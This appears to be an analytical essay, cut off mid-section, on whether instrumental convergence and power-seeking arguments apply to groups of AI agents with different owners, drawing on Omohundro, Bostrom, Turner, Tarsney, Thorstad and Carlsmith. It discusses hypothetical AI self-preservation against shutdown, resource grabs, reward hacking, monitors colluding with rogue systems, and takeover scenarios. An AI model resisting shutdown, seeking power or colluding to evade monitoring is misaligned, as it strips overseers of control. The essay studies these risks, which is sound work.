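# Do power-seeking and instrumental convergence arguments apply to AI collectives without a unified goal?

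## What does the argument say, and what is a collective without a unified goal?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few intermediate aims, such as getting resources and staying in operation, help with so many different goals that even very different agents will tend to adopt them. Philosophers and AI researchers use it to explain why a capable AI system might seek power even though nobody built it to. They usually state it for one agent with one set of goals. But AI agents (programs that choose and carry out actions) often work in groups, and the members of a group may have different owners, different instructions and nobody in charge of them all. Whether the claim applies to such groups depends on what the single-agent argument assumes.

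### The argument for one agent

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because doing so helps it achieve something else. For a chess robot whose final goal is to win games, getting electricity is an instrumental goal, because the robot can't win without it.

The chess robot comes from *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference presentation of that paper, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. He added that he did not care what the goal was, or whether engineers had built the system from neural nets or theorem provers.

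If someone unplugs the robot, it plays no more chess, so a robot that maximises its expected number of wins has a reason to prevent the unplugging. A scoring rule that counts only chess wins doesn't penalise hurting the person at the plug. The robot also has a reason to get more computing power, which lets it search more moves, and money, which buys chess books and tutors. Improving its search algorithm takes resources once and helps for as long as the robot runs. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) sorts these tendencies into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. Omohundro also argued that a system has a reason to copy itself, since the loss of any one copy matters less when many are running. He thought each copy would still usually want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others',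 so even identical agents would not trust each other completely.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the claim its name and its standard wording. Some instrumental goals, he wrote, would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner tug. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, and nobody has a drive to do it. He discussed five such goals:

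- Self-preservation. If an agent's final goal lies in the future, the agent can usually do more for it by still being around.
- Goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals. A later version of the agent with other goals would work for something else.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and more information tend to produce better decisions, whatever the decisions are for.
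- Technological perfection, or more efficient ways of turning given inputs into whatever the agent values.
- Resource acquisition. With mature technology, matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any goal, and surplus resources can go into backups and defences.

Bostrom says "a wide range" rather than "all", and he spends a good part of the paper on exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. New technology takes resources to obtain and learn. An agent may even have reason to change its final goals, for instance so that others can verify that it will keep a promise. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, likewise excluded some "perverse" goals from the argument, such as turning oneself off, though he thought them irrelevant to most real systems.

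An agent with a modest-looking goal may still seek ever more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check the count repeatedly, and it would keep acquiring resources for ever-smaller gains in certainty as long as doing so had no relevant downside and no other action looked better. The example depends on those conditions, since an agent that had to pay for computing power would stop checking fairly soon.

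The dramatic version of resource acquisition, in which a system expands without limit into space, concerns what Bostrom calls a singleton, a superintelligent agent with no significant rivals or opposition. Agents that compete with others of similar power may find that investing in more resources isn't worthwhile, and a latecomer may find everything taken. Bostrom says that the strategic considerations among several superintelligences are not fully understood and may importantly qualify his examples. The thesis is therefore best supported for a single dominant agent, the case least like a collective. But rivalry can also give agents more reason to acquire things. Bostrom notes that people accumulate a great deal for social reasons such as status and influence, which exist only where there are other people. It is therefore not obvious in advance whether competition raises or lowers the total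 amount acquired.

### From resources to power over people

Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whatever one's goals. Resources, continued operation and skill all add to it. Alexander Turner and colleagues later defined power formally and proved theorems about it. People matter to the argument because they hold resources that the agent could use and because they can switch it off or change its goals. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to remove threats to itself. It might cooperate with people for years, as long as cooperation produced the most digits, and turn against them once it didn't.

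Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, connect this to the way developers train current models. Human feedback rewards a model for appearing harmless as well as for getting results, and they argue that a model trained this way could acquire goals its developers never intended. A sufficiently general system with such goals would likely pursue them by acquiring resources, proliferating and avoiding shutdown. They present this as a hypothesis about systems much more capable than the models of the time, and their evidence is for individual steps in the process more than for the whole.

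*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), uses Joe Carlsmith's six-premise version of the full argument from instrumental convergence to catastrophe. The premises are that (1) by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build powerful, agentic AI systems; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) building aligned systems, whose goals suit us, will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways; (5) this will scale until humanity has lost all power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Instrumental convergence supports premise 3 and, above all, premise 4.

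Thorstad objects that Bostrom's wording conflates two claims. Goal realization is the claim that certain means would help many agents reach their goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that those agents will pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Catastrophe requires something stronger still, that agents pursue the means so far that humanity permanently loses control. The example applies to AI only if AI systems have competing values that restrain them as his do, which is what the two sides disagree about. The distinction holds either way, and it matters more for groups than for individuals, because a means can be useful to every member of a group without the group itself being an agent that pursues it.

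Carlsmith's premises use the plural "systems", so the argument allows for more than one AI. But it requires each dangerous system to have its own goals and to seek power to achieve them.

### Four kinds of collective

Omohundro (2016) wrote that the drives apply to "any system which is trying to accomplish something", and he listed committees, companies and insect hives alongside biological minds. This is at least plausible for a company with a board and a strategy. It is harder to tell whether a system is trying to accomplish something when it consists of many agents that serve different people, because the whole doesn't necessarily have a goal just because each agent does. Omohundro had touched on this difficulty in his 2008 talk, where he remarked that irrationality in a whole often comes from a conflict between two or more parts that are each locally rational. Drexler (2019) goes further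 in *Reframing Superintelligence* and models advanced AI as a large set of task-focused services, which he denies is equivalent to one agent.

A non-unified collective is a set of interacting AI systems with no common goal and no central decision-maker. Groups of agents fit this definition to different degrees, and four kinds cover most of the range. The most unified kind consists of copies of one model working on the same task, such as a hundred instances searching one codebase for the same bug. The next is a team in which an orchestrating agent splits up a job, assigns the pieces to other agents and assembles the results. The third is a market, in which agents buy, sell and negotiate on behalf of different owners. The least unified kind is a population whose members share only an environment. For example, two agents that slow each other down by querying the same website belong to such a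 population, even if neither has any record of the other.

| Collective | Weights | Goal | Messages | Resources | Non-unified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies on one task | Same | Same | Usually direct, or through common files | One budget | No |
| Orchestrated team | Same or different | The orchestrator's, cut into subtasks | Mostly through the orchestrator | One budget, which the orchestrator divides | No |
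| Market | Same or different | Each owner's own | Offers, prices, contracts | Separate, and open to trade | Yes |
| Population in one environment | Same or different | Each agent's own | None necessary | Whatever the environment holds in common | Yes |

Agents with the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds, need not have the same goal. One copy of a model can be instructed to bargain for the buyer of a house and another for the seller. Bostrom suggests that software agents could duplicate themselves, swap memories and download skills, so a population of them might look more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. For some purposes, he suggests, it would be better to distinguish the processes in such a population by their final values than by their bodies or memories. By that criterion, the hundred bug-hunters count as one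 and the two bargainers as two.

But identical weights could still matter in a market. Copies of one model are likely to have similar habits and may respond to the same situation in the same way without communicating. That can make a group's behaviour more uniform than its goals, which is a reason to consider weights and goals separately.

An orchestrated team is hard to classify. It formally counts as unified because it has a central decision-maker, but the orchestrator may see only short summaries of what the other agents did, and an agent told to "make all the tests pass" can comply in ways that defeat the purpose of the job. The more choices the subordinate agents make on their own, the less the orchestrator's goal predicts what the team will do. A collective can also become more unified. Bostrom points out that agents able to change their own goals, and to let others inspect the change,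 could use this to enforce deals with one another. A market of such agents might become quite unified even though its members began with different owners and aims.

### Three firms and one market

In an invented example from the loose end of the range, a dairy, a bus operator and a printing works each run three AI agents. Each firm judges its pricing agent on profit margin, its purchasing agent on cost, and its maintenance agent, which schedules repairs, on how rarely machines break down. The firms bought their agents from different suppliers. All nine agents rent computing power by the hour from the same market, where the price rises with demand.

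Managers at the dairy can switch off the dairy's agents and nobody else's. The company that operates the computing market matches bids with machines but does not control what the renters do. No person or agent is responsible for all nine agents together. Each firm is more unified than the whole because its three agents answer to the same managers, but those agents have separate targets that can conflict. For example, the purchasing agent can cut costs by ordering cheap bearings, which the maintenance agent then has to replace.

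Extra computing power would help all nine agents. A pricing agent could test more prices before choosing, a purchasing agent could compare more suppliers, and a maintenance agent could forecast failures better. Suppose the nine agents together rent 900 hours of computing in January and 1,800 in December, although no agent's target includes that total.

Asking whether this collective "seeks power" mixes up two questions, whether it will accumulate resources and whether it has goals. Accumulation means a rise in the total resources or influence that the collective controls, whether or not anything in it aims at the rise, so we can answer the first question by adding up the rentals and finding out why they grew. We can't answer the second from rental receipts alone, because it depends on whether it is correct, or at least useful for prediction, to ascribe goals to the nine agents as a group,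 beyond their nine separate targets and the wishes of three sets of managers.

The answers to these questions can differ. Farmers who each drill a well may drain an aquifer without any of them meaning to, and a jury can reach a verdict as a body without accumulating anything. The answers for the nine agents affect what to expect when somebody intervenes. If the rise to 1,800 hours is a side effect of nine separate targets, changing the targets or the price of computing should reduce it, and the group as a whole has no reason to resist. If the group has a goal that the extra hours serve, Omohundro's chess robot is the better comparison, and cutting the supply of computing in one place may lead the group to look elsewhere.

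## Which steps of the argument need a single agent?

The argument about Omohundro's chess robot starts from the claim that electricity would help the robot win. The next claim is that the robot will act to keep its electricity, and the last is that a far more capable system will take control away from people. A claim similar to the first is true of the nine agents that rent computing power, because extra hours would help every one of them. The later claims are about choices, and in a group it is much less clear who or what makes them.

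"A single agent" can also mean different things. The argument may need at least one agent with goals somewhere in the system. It may instead need the whole system to act as one agent, or one agent to be far more powerful than everything around it. A market of AI agents easily contains an agent with goals, but the market is unlikely to count as one agent, since it has no common goal and nobody in charge.

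### From a useful means to an agent that pursues it

Bostrom's definition moves from goal realization (a means would help an agent achieve its goal) to goal pursuit (agents will pursue that means) with the word "implying". Thorstad thinks the implication fails, as in his bank example, because an agent usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one of them. He adds that arguments for this step often assume that an AI system has goals and optimises them, roughly like an expected-utility maximiser, which scores every possible outcome and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted score. Real systems may not work like that, though he doesn't press the point.

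Thorstad's scruples restrain him because he is both the person who would get the money and the person who cares about the law. In a group, goals that might restrain one another can belong to different members. If the dairy's purchasing agent buys up computing time, the printing works' agents lose out, but the purchasing agent's target gives it no reason to count their loss. The other agents can outbid it, and their managers can complain to the market's operator. This restraint lasts only as long as the opponents are strong enough to impose it, so a group with many goals doesn't automatically have the safeguard that many goals may provide within one mind.

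People usually defend the claim that AI agents will pursue goals on a dangerous scale by arguing that developers will deploy misaligned ones. Thorstad grants that small failures are common. One agent, rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys and then, where there were plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks no such example comes close to the degree of misalignment that the power-seeking argument needs. His evidence that language models do better is weaker. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is a poor guide to how it will act when it has tools and a long task.

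The argument from misalignment has a different gap when applied to collectives. In the definitions that Thorstad surveys, misalignment is a fault in an AI system's goals or in the behaviour that results from them. All nine agents could pursue exactly the targets their managers chose and still have a combined effect that no manager wanted. The argument doesn't cover that case, because no agent has the wrong goal.

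### A theorem about one optimal policy

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to replace the informal step with a proof. They used a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). It consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects at least as much total reward as any other. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

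They took power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measured it by how well an optimal agent would do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the most discounted reward that any policy can collect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over some chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The future rewards that remain have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives a weighted average. POWER is therefore the reward per step that an optimal agent can expect to get from s. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can pick the better of two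 states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such rewards.

These values depend on the chosen distribution. If all the reward sits on shutdown, then shutdown has the most POWER of any state. The theorems avoid this dependence with a symmetry argument. Suppose an agent can go left into a small room or right into a larger one that contains a copy of the small one, and it can't come back from either. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards in the small room with those on the matching states in the larger room makes right the better choice. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right. Turner and colleagues describe the rearrangements of a reward function as casting votes, and at least as many of them favour right as favour left.

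Shutdown can be modelled as a single state that the agent can never leave. For agents that maximise their long-run average reward, Turner and colleagues prove that under most reward functions the agent does better to end up somewhere other than any one such state, provided there are enough alternatives. In Pac-Man, for example, a ghost that catches the player sends the game into a permanent "game over" state. Most possible reward functions on Pac-Man's states make it better not to die at once, although few of them resemble the game's real score. This tendency depends on the environment, and Turner and colleagues also construct one in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

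For example, suppose an agent can either do one of three jobs forever or enter a permanent "off" state, and the reward for each of these four outcomes is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. An optimal agent picks the outcome with the highest reward. Each outcome is equally likely to have it, so the agent avoids "off" with probability 3/4. Counting the rearrangements of a single reward function gives the same answer. If the rewards are 10, 7, 4 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. "Off" gets the 10 in 6 of them, and the agent stays on in the other 18.

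The 3/4 is the proportion of goals for which an agent avoids "off". An agent with a particular goal either avoids it or doesn't. In this calculation, the agent usually avoids "off" because it is only one of four outcomes, not because it is especially unattractive. The agent avoids the first job with probability 3/4 too.

### What counting goals can and can't support

Thorstad objects to this feature. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter and never leave. If six kinds of sheep-counting replace "off" in the four-outcome case, there are nine outcomes, and an optimal agent ends up counting sheep with probability 2/3. If the number of states is a good guide to behaviour, developers can make most agents harmless by teaching them about Dreamland. But perhaps a sophisticated agent would see that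 the six kinds of sheep-counting are much the same and value them alike. Then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour in the shutdown case too.

He also doubts that an agent might easily have had the rearranged goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers produces the values of a mugger, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that some rearrangements may be likelier than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

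Finally, an agent that avoids shutdown won't necessarily try to take over. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies that give enough weight to future rewards will accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

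These objections seem strong against anyone who reads the 3/4 as a forecast. They don't refute the weaker point that an agent whose goal concerns the outside world usually can't do much to achieve it while switched off. But that point rests on what the goal is about, and counting states adds little support.

### Where the theorem assumes one agent

The theorem concerns one policy that is optimal for one reward function. The agent always sees which state it is in, and its policy is optimal for the true transition probabilities, so in effect it knows how its environment works. The theorem can represent other agents only as part of that environment, with their behavior built into the fixed transition probabilities. It therefore doesn't cover a market in which eight agents keep changing their bidding rules in response to the ninth. This limitation is one reason researchers have built multi-agent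 versions of POWER. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower other agents.

Suppose each of the nine agents faces its own four-outcome choice, and their goals are independent. The probability that at least one avoids "off" is 1 − (1/4)⁹, or over 99.999%. The probability that all nine avoid it is (3/4)⁹, or about 7.5%. If the nine are instead copies with the same goal, both probabilities are 75%. Adding agents with unrelated goals therefore makes it almost certain that some member has a reason to stay on, but unlikely that every member does. If one switch controls all nine, neither figure applies, because the probability that the group avoids "off" depends on the rule that combines their choices.

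The requirement of optimality may matter less. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extended the results to a wide range of "parametrically retargetable" procedures, roughly those that a person can redirect towards different results by changing their settings. He also found that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake. Such a procedure doesn't have to be a mind or have beliefs, so a whole market might qualify if changing its members' instructions could redirect its overall result as easily towards one outcome as towards another. It is hard to say whether any real market is this steerable, and conflicting instructions may make it less so.

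Turner's dissertation opens with two imagined futures, which he calls implausibly specific. In one, agents that trained together become very capable, collude, and take resources from people. In the other, thousands of narrow machine-learning systems compete for people's attention and money, nobody can uproot them, and humanity has effectively lost control of its future. Agents seeking power to achieve their goals would explain the first future. The second doesn't require any system to aim for that outcome, and the theorems would apply at most to each system separately.

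### Ranking power without knowing the goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a more general version of the claim. He replaces the stream of discounted rewards with a decision tree, a branching series of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility and can score the outcomes in any way. To represent ignorance of its goals, he draws the scores at random under three conditions. A scoring stays equally likely if two outcomes swap scores, no region of possible scorings has zero probability, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome.

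If one option offers every lottery that another does, plus some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to take the wider option. If the wider option extends the range in every direction, the agent takes it with probability 1, and will even accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing, which leads to the same outcomes as its destruction. Free information fits too, since the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney is more cautious about money, energy and computing power, which fit only on the idealised assumption that they help with any end.

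Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so each condition rarely holds exactly. Tarsney therefore also counts one option as wider than another if its range is wider once the outcomes are relabeled. Even then, many pairs of options have no ranking, and he proves that this is unavoidable. His proof compares two options over four outcomes. One lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. The other lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the rest with a probability of 1/6.

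| Agent's scores | Strike one out | Boost one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers to eliminate the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent prefers to make the one good outcome more likely. No single ranking by power predicts both choices, so predicting an agent's choice here requires knowing something about its goals.

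This disagreement can arise inside a non-unified collective. Almost any day without a breakdown satisfies the bus operator's maintenance agent, while a pricing agent that looks for the single most profitable price is hard to satisfy. Even if both seek power in Tarsney's sense, they may disagree about which of two options gives more of it.

Tarsney leaves open what happens if an agent is averse to power-seeking in itself, which bears on Thorstad's bank robbery example. Such an aversion would rule out any prediction with probability 1, but Tarsney suspects that the weaker tendencies would survive, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's basic preferences has no reason to think it more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. That symmetry looks doubtful for agents whose developers have trained them to avoid seizing control, and Tarsney doesn't claim that real agents will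 have random goals.

### Can a scattered group have near-absolute power?

The gaps in the ranking matter least for the most powerful positions. Every expected-utility maximiser likes absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, at least as much as any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining such power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by trying. He thinks it may have relatively little predictive value in a world with many strong parties, where seeking power is risky and closes off some good options. This matches Bostrom's view that the dramatic version concerns a single dominant agent.

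Whether a dispersed collective can be in that position depends on what it means for a group to be able to do something. The workers in a country could stop its economy if they all stayed at home, but no worker can do that alone, and the workers as a body can do it only if something, such as a union, gets them to act together. AI agents that ran a country's power stations, payments and food deliveries might jointly hold near-absolute power over it in the same sense. But Tarsney's result concerns an agent that compares its available strategies and picks one. While the AI agents remain scattered, nobody can choose to use their joint power, so his result gives no reason to expect them to seek it or use it.

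The members are unlikely to get near absolute power on their own either. When people want different things and won't defer, one person's power comes partly at the expense of another's. Power isn't scarce in every group. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza each have absolute power over the toppings if they are all so meek that they go along with any suggestion. But agents that bargain for competing owners are more like friends who won't defer. They limit each other for as long as they stay roughly matched and keep opposing each other. If one pulls far ahead, the case becomes the familiar one of a dominant agent, and if they start to act together, the collective is no longer so scattered.

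### Several systems that seek power

A person who depends on those power stations may not care much whether one agent or twenty could cut the supply. Carlsmith takes up this side of the matter in a later essay, which sets out when an AI system would "go rogue", meaning that it would seek power in ways its developers did not intend. He admits that his own earlier work was too vague about the incentives, and he lists three groups of prerequisites:

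- Agency. The system searches over plans, its behaviour comes from that planning, it sticks to a plan once it has chosen one, and it considers plans that involve going rogue.
- Motivation. The system cares about consequences in the world, over a long enough period to get power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, however useful they would be.
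- Incentives. Going rogue is better, by the system's own standards, than its best alternative.

He illustrates the incentives with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank fits this scheme, since he could use the money but minds too much what he would have to do to get it.

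Carlsmith thinks developers are likely to build systems that meet most of the agency and motivation conditions, because good AI employees would need to meet them. The incentives are less certain and depend most on how dominant the system is. A system that could take over the world easily and in many ways runs little risk of failing, and it can look for a way that doesn't violate its scruples. Even a mild preference for power could then be enough to make it try. Without such an advantage, it is much harder to conclude that a system will seek power just because power would be useful to it.

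Each of these conditions applies to whatever does the planning. In the market for computing time, any of the nine agents might plan, but the market itself doesn't search over plans or stick to one. Carlsmith, however, treats an agent built out of modular AI parts as one agent, so an orchestrated team could meet the conditions as a whole even if none of its parts did. When counting AIs, he provisionally treats each copy of a set of weights as one AI, though he finds the result odd because a single conversation with a chatbot may involve several copies. He thinks the count matters less than how easily the systems can coordinate, how motivated they are to do so, and how likely they are to go wrong together.

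He thinks the danger does not require one dominant system. He describes a "global vulnerability condition", in which people stay in control only because their restrictions on AI systems hold or because the systems don't choose to seek power. He thinks people may well be able to prevent a single system from dominating, but mainly by using other powerful AI systems to check it, which leaves people exposed to those other systems. The systems might collude, for example if an AI that monitors another approves behaviour that it recognises as a grab for power. They might also go rogue separately, for example if people turn to one company's model for help against another's and it goes rogue too.

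Both routes need more explaining than the case of one dominant system, because several systems have to be misaligned at once. Colluding systems must be able to coordinate and must want to. They might not want to, because an agreement between systems with different goals shrinks each one's share, and an agreement with people might suit them better. Systems that act separately must act close enough together in time that people can't deal with one before the next begins. Carlsmith suggests that a war or natural disaster might change the incentives of many systems at the same time, or that the first attempt might prompt others. Systems trained in similar ways are also more likely to go wrong in similar ways.

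His account thus still requires agents, but not a single dominant one. Each system that goes rogue does so in pursuit of its own goals. When the systems act separately, the group remains non-unified, and the single-agent argument has to hold for each of them. When they collude, they share at least a plan, which brings them closer to being one agent.

| Step | What it requires | Does a non-unified collective supply it? |
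|---|---|---|
| Some means, such as computing time, would help with many goals (goal realization) | Goals that the means serves | Yes, in its members |
| Most reward functions favour staying on and keeping options open | One policy, optimal for one reward function, in a fixed environment | Its members might, roughly; the whole does not |
| Something pursues the means (goal pursuit) | A planner that cares about consequences for long enough and expects to gain overall | Its members may; the whole does only if their choices combine as if they came from one goal |
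| The pursuit outweighs risks and scruples | An easy route to near-absolute power, or else strong ambition and weak scruples | No easy route while its members stay opposed and roughly matched; a member may still be ambitious |
| People lose control | One dominant agent, a coalition, or several agents that go rogue separately at about the same time | Possibly, through separate attempts; a coalition would make it more unified |

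## When does a group behave as if it had one goal?

A group itself counts as a planner only if its members' choices combine as if they came from one goal. A group can make inconsistent choices even when each member's choices are consistent, and the usual reasons for expecting a capable agent to get rid of its inconsistencies only partly apply to groups.

### Consistent members, inconsistent group

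Suppose the dairy lets its three agents vote on whether to sign a one-year, fixed-price contract for computing time. Its managers have told them that the dairy should sign if and only if its workload will grow and the market price will rise.

| Agent | Will the workload grow? | Will the price rise? | Sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Purchasing | Yes | No | No |
| Maintenance | No | Yes | No |
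| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but by majority vote the group accepts both conditions for signing and still refuses to sign. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

The dairy can avoid the contradiction by changing its decision rule, the procedure that turns the members' choices into what the group does. If the agents vote only on the two conditions and the dairy derives the answer, it signs, although two of its three agents oppose signing. If they vote only on signing, it refuses, although a majority accepts each of the conditions that were supposed to decide the question. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can accept every combination of consistent views, count all members equally, treat every question in the same way and always produce consistent answers.

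A group that derives its answers from agreed conditions can therefore hold a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat some groups as agents. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) summarises List and Pettit's account as requiring states that represent the world, states that motivate the group, and a capacity to process both. The members don't need to share beliefs or desires.

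Some philosophers reply that this overlooks strategic voting under such a rule. If the dairy votes on the two conditions, the purchasing agent can get the refusal it wants by voting "no" on the workload, against its own view. An outsider who treated the dairy as one agent would then conclude that it expects no growth, although two of its three agents do.

Goals are no easier to combine than judgments. Suppose the pricing agent scores a long contract 10 and a short one 0, while the purchasing agent scores them 0 and 6. Adding the scores favours the long contract, 10 to 6. Doubling the purchasing agent's scores reverses the result without changing any choice that agent would make on its own. An expected-utility maximiser makes the same choices if all its scores are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant, so its behaviour doesn't determine which scale to use. Combining several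 utility functions into a group goal therefore requires something more, such as a convention that sets every agent's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1, or a payment in money, which gives more weight to agents with more of it. Soares (2023), in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, suggests using what each agent considers fair.

Markets don't usually trade off their members' preferences on one scale. In Soares's dialogue, two traders both want peppers and mushrooms, but Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. In a simplified version, they own 100 of each between them, and an outsider offers 10 peppers for 10 mushrooms. The market accepts if Alice owns nearly everything and refuses if Bob does. The totals are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how wealth is distributed between the traders, and no preference over the totals explains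 both decisions.

### Do losses force a group to become consistent?

Many writers on AI safety have argued that capable agents will end up maximising expected utility, because agents that don't will lose things they value. In a money pump, for example, someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X pays a small fee for each swap and ends up with the original item and less money. If this argument also held for groups, competition would tend to turn successful groups into single agents, and the instrumental convergence argument would apply to them directly.

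A group that decides by majority vote can be money-pumped even if no member has circular preferences. Suppose three agents rank three suppliers X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. If the group starts with Y, a majority will vote to pay to switch to X, then to Z, then back to Y, so the group pays three times and ends up with its original supplier.

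But a group can avoid the pump without acquiring a single goal. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) gives the example of a committee choosing a pizza topping, where one member wants pepperoni, another wants mushrooms, and any change needs the consent of both. The committee keeps whichever topping it has. Nobody can pump it, because it never accepts a change that leaves a member worse off. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, provided they contain no cycles. A market is similar, since people trade only if they are willing to.

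The committee's preferences are incomplete. It doesn't prefer pepperoni to mushrooms or mushrooms to pepperoni, and it isn't indifferent either. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) explains the difference by slightly improving one option. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if it gains a dollar. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar comes with the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps can't be represented as maximising expected utility, because that requires complete preferences, meaning that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent.

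Thornley examined the theorems cited for the claim that agents who don't maximise expected utility lose out, and found that none establishes it. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, lists the conditions, including completeness, under which an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility function, and it isn't about losses. The Complete Class Theorem does concern strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes completeness. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, gives a more precise version of the claim and proves that this version is false in general.

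Thornley also rejects a money-pump argument for completeness. Suppose an agent has gaps in its preferences between A and B, and between B and A-minus, a slightly worse version of A. If it can keep A or give it up for a later choice between B and A-minus, it might give up A and then take A-minus, which it likes less. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. Under some assumptions, such as that the agent knows which offers are coming, this policy never requires it to act against its preferences, so it can avoid the loss without filling the gaps.

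This seems a good answer for one agent. A group needs some way to carry out the policy, because one member may have turned down A and another may face the choice between B and A-minus. A committee that requires unanimity for every change doesn't need a record of past choices. Each change leaves every member at least as well off as before, so the committee can't reach a state that they all like less than an earlier one. The three agents choosing suppliers by majority don't have this protection.

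Groups can also lose money without having inconsistent preferences. Suppose the dairy's agent thinks it 70% likely that the price of computing will rise, and the bus operator's agent thinks it 60% likely that it won't. An outsider sells the dairy's agent a ticket that pays $100 if the price rises, for $65, and sells the other a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't, for $55. Both agents expect to gain $5. The outsider collects $120, pays out $100 whatever happens, and keeps $20. Similarly, Nau and McCardle (1990) point out in *Coherent Behavior in Games* that players may each avoid strategies that would expose them individually to a sure loss, yet together play in a way that lets an observer profit by dealing with several of them at once.

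The $20 loss shows up only when someone adds the two accounts together. If both agents worked for the dairy, its managers would see the loss and have a reason to stop it. But the dairy and the bus operator have separate accounts, and neither agent has made a mistake by its own standards. Exploitation therefore puts pressure on whoever bears the total loss, and in a collective without a unified goal, there may be no one who does.

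### Contracts can do what losses don't

Soares later persuaded Wentworth to change his mind about committees. Their disagreement had involved two standards: not losing resources to a money pump, and not passing up certain gains. A committee with vetoes meets the first but may fail the second.

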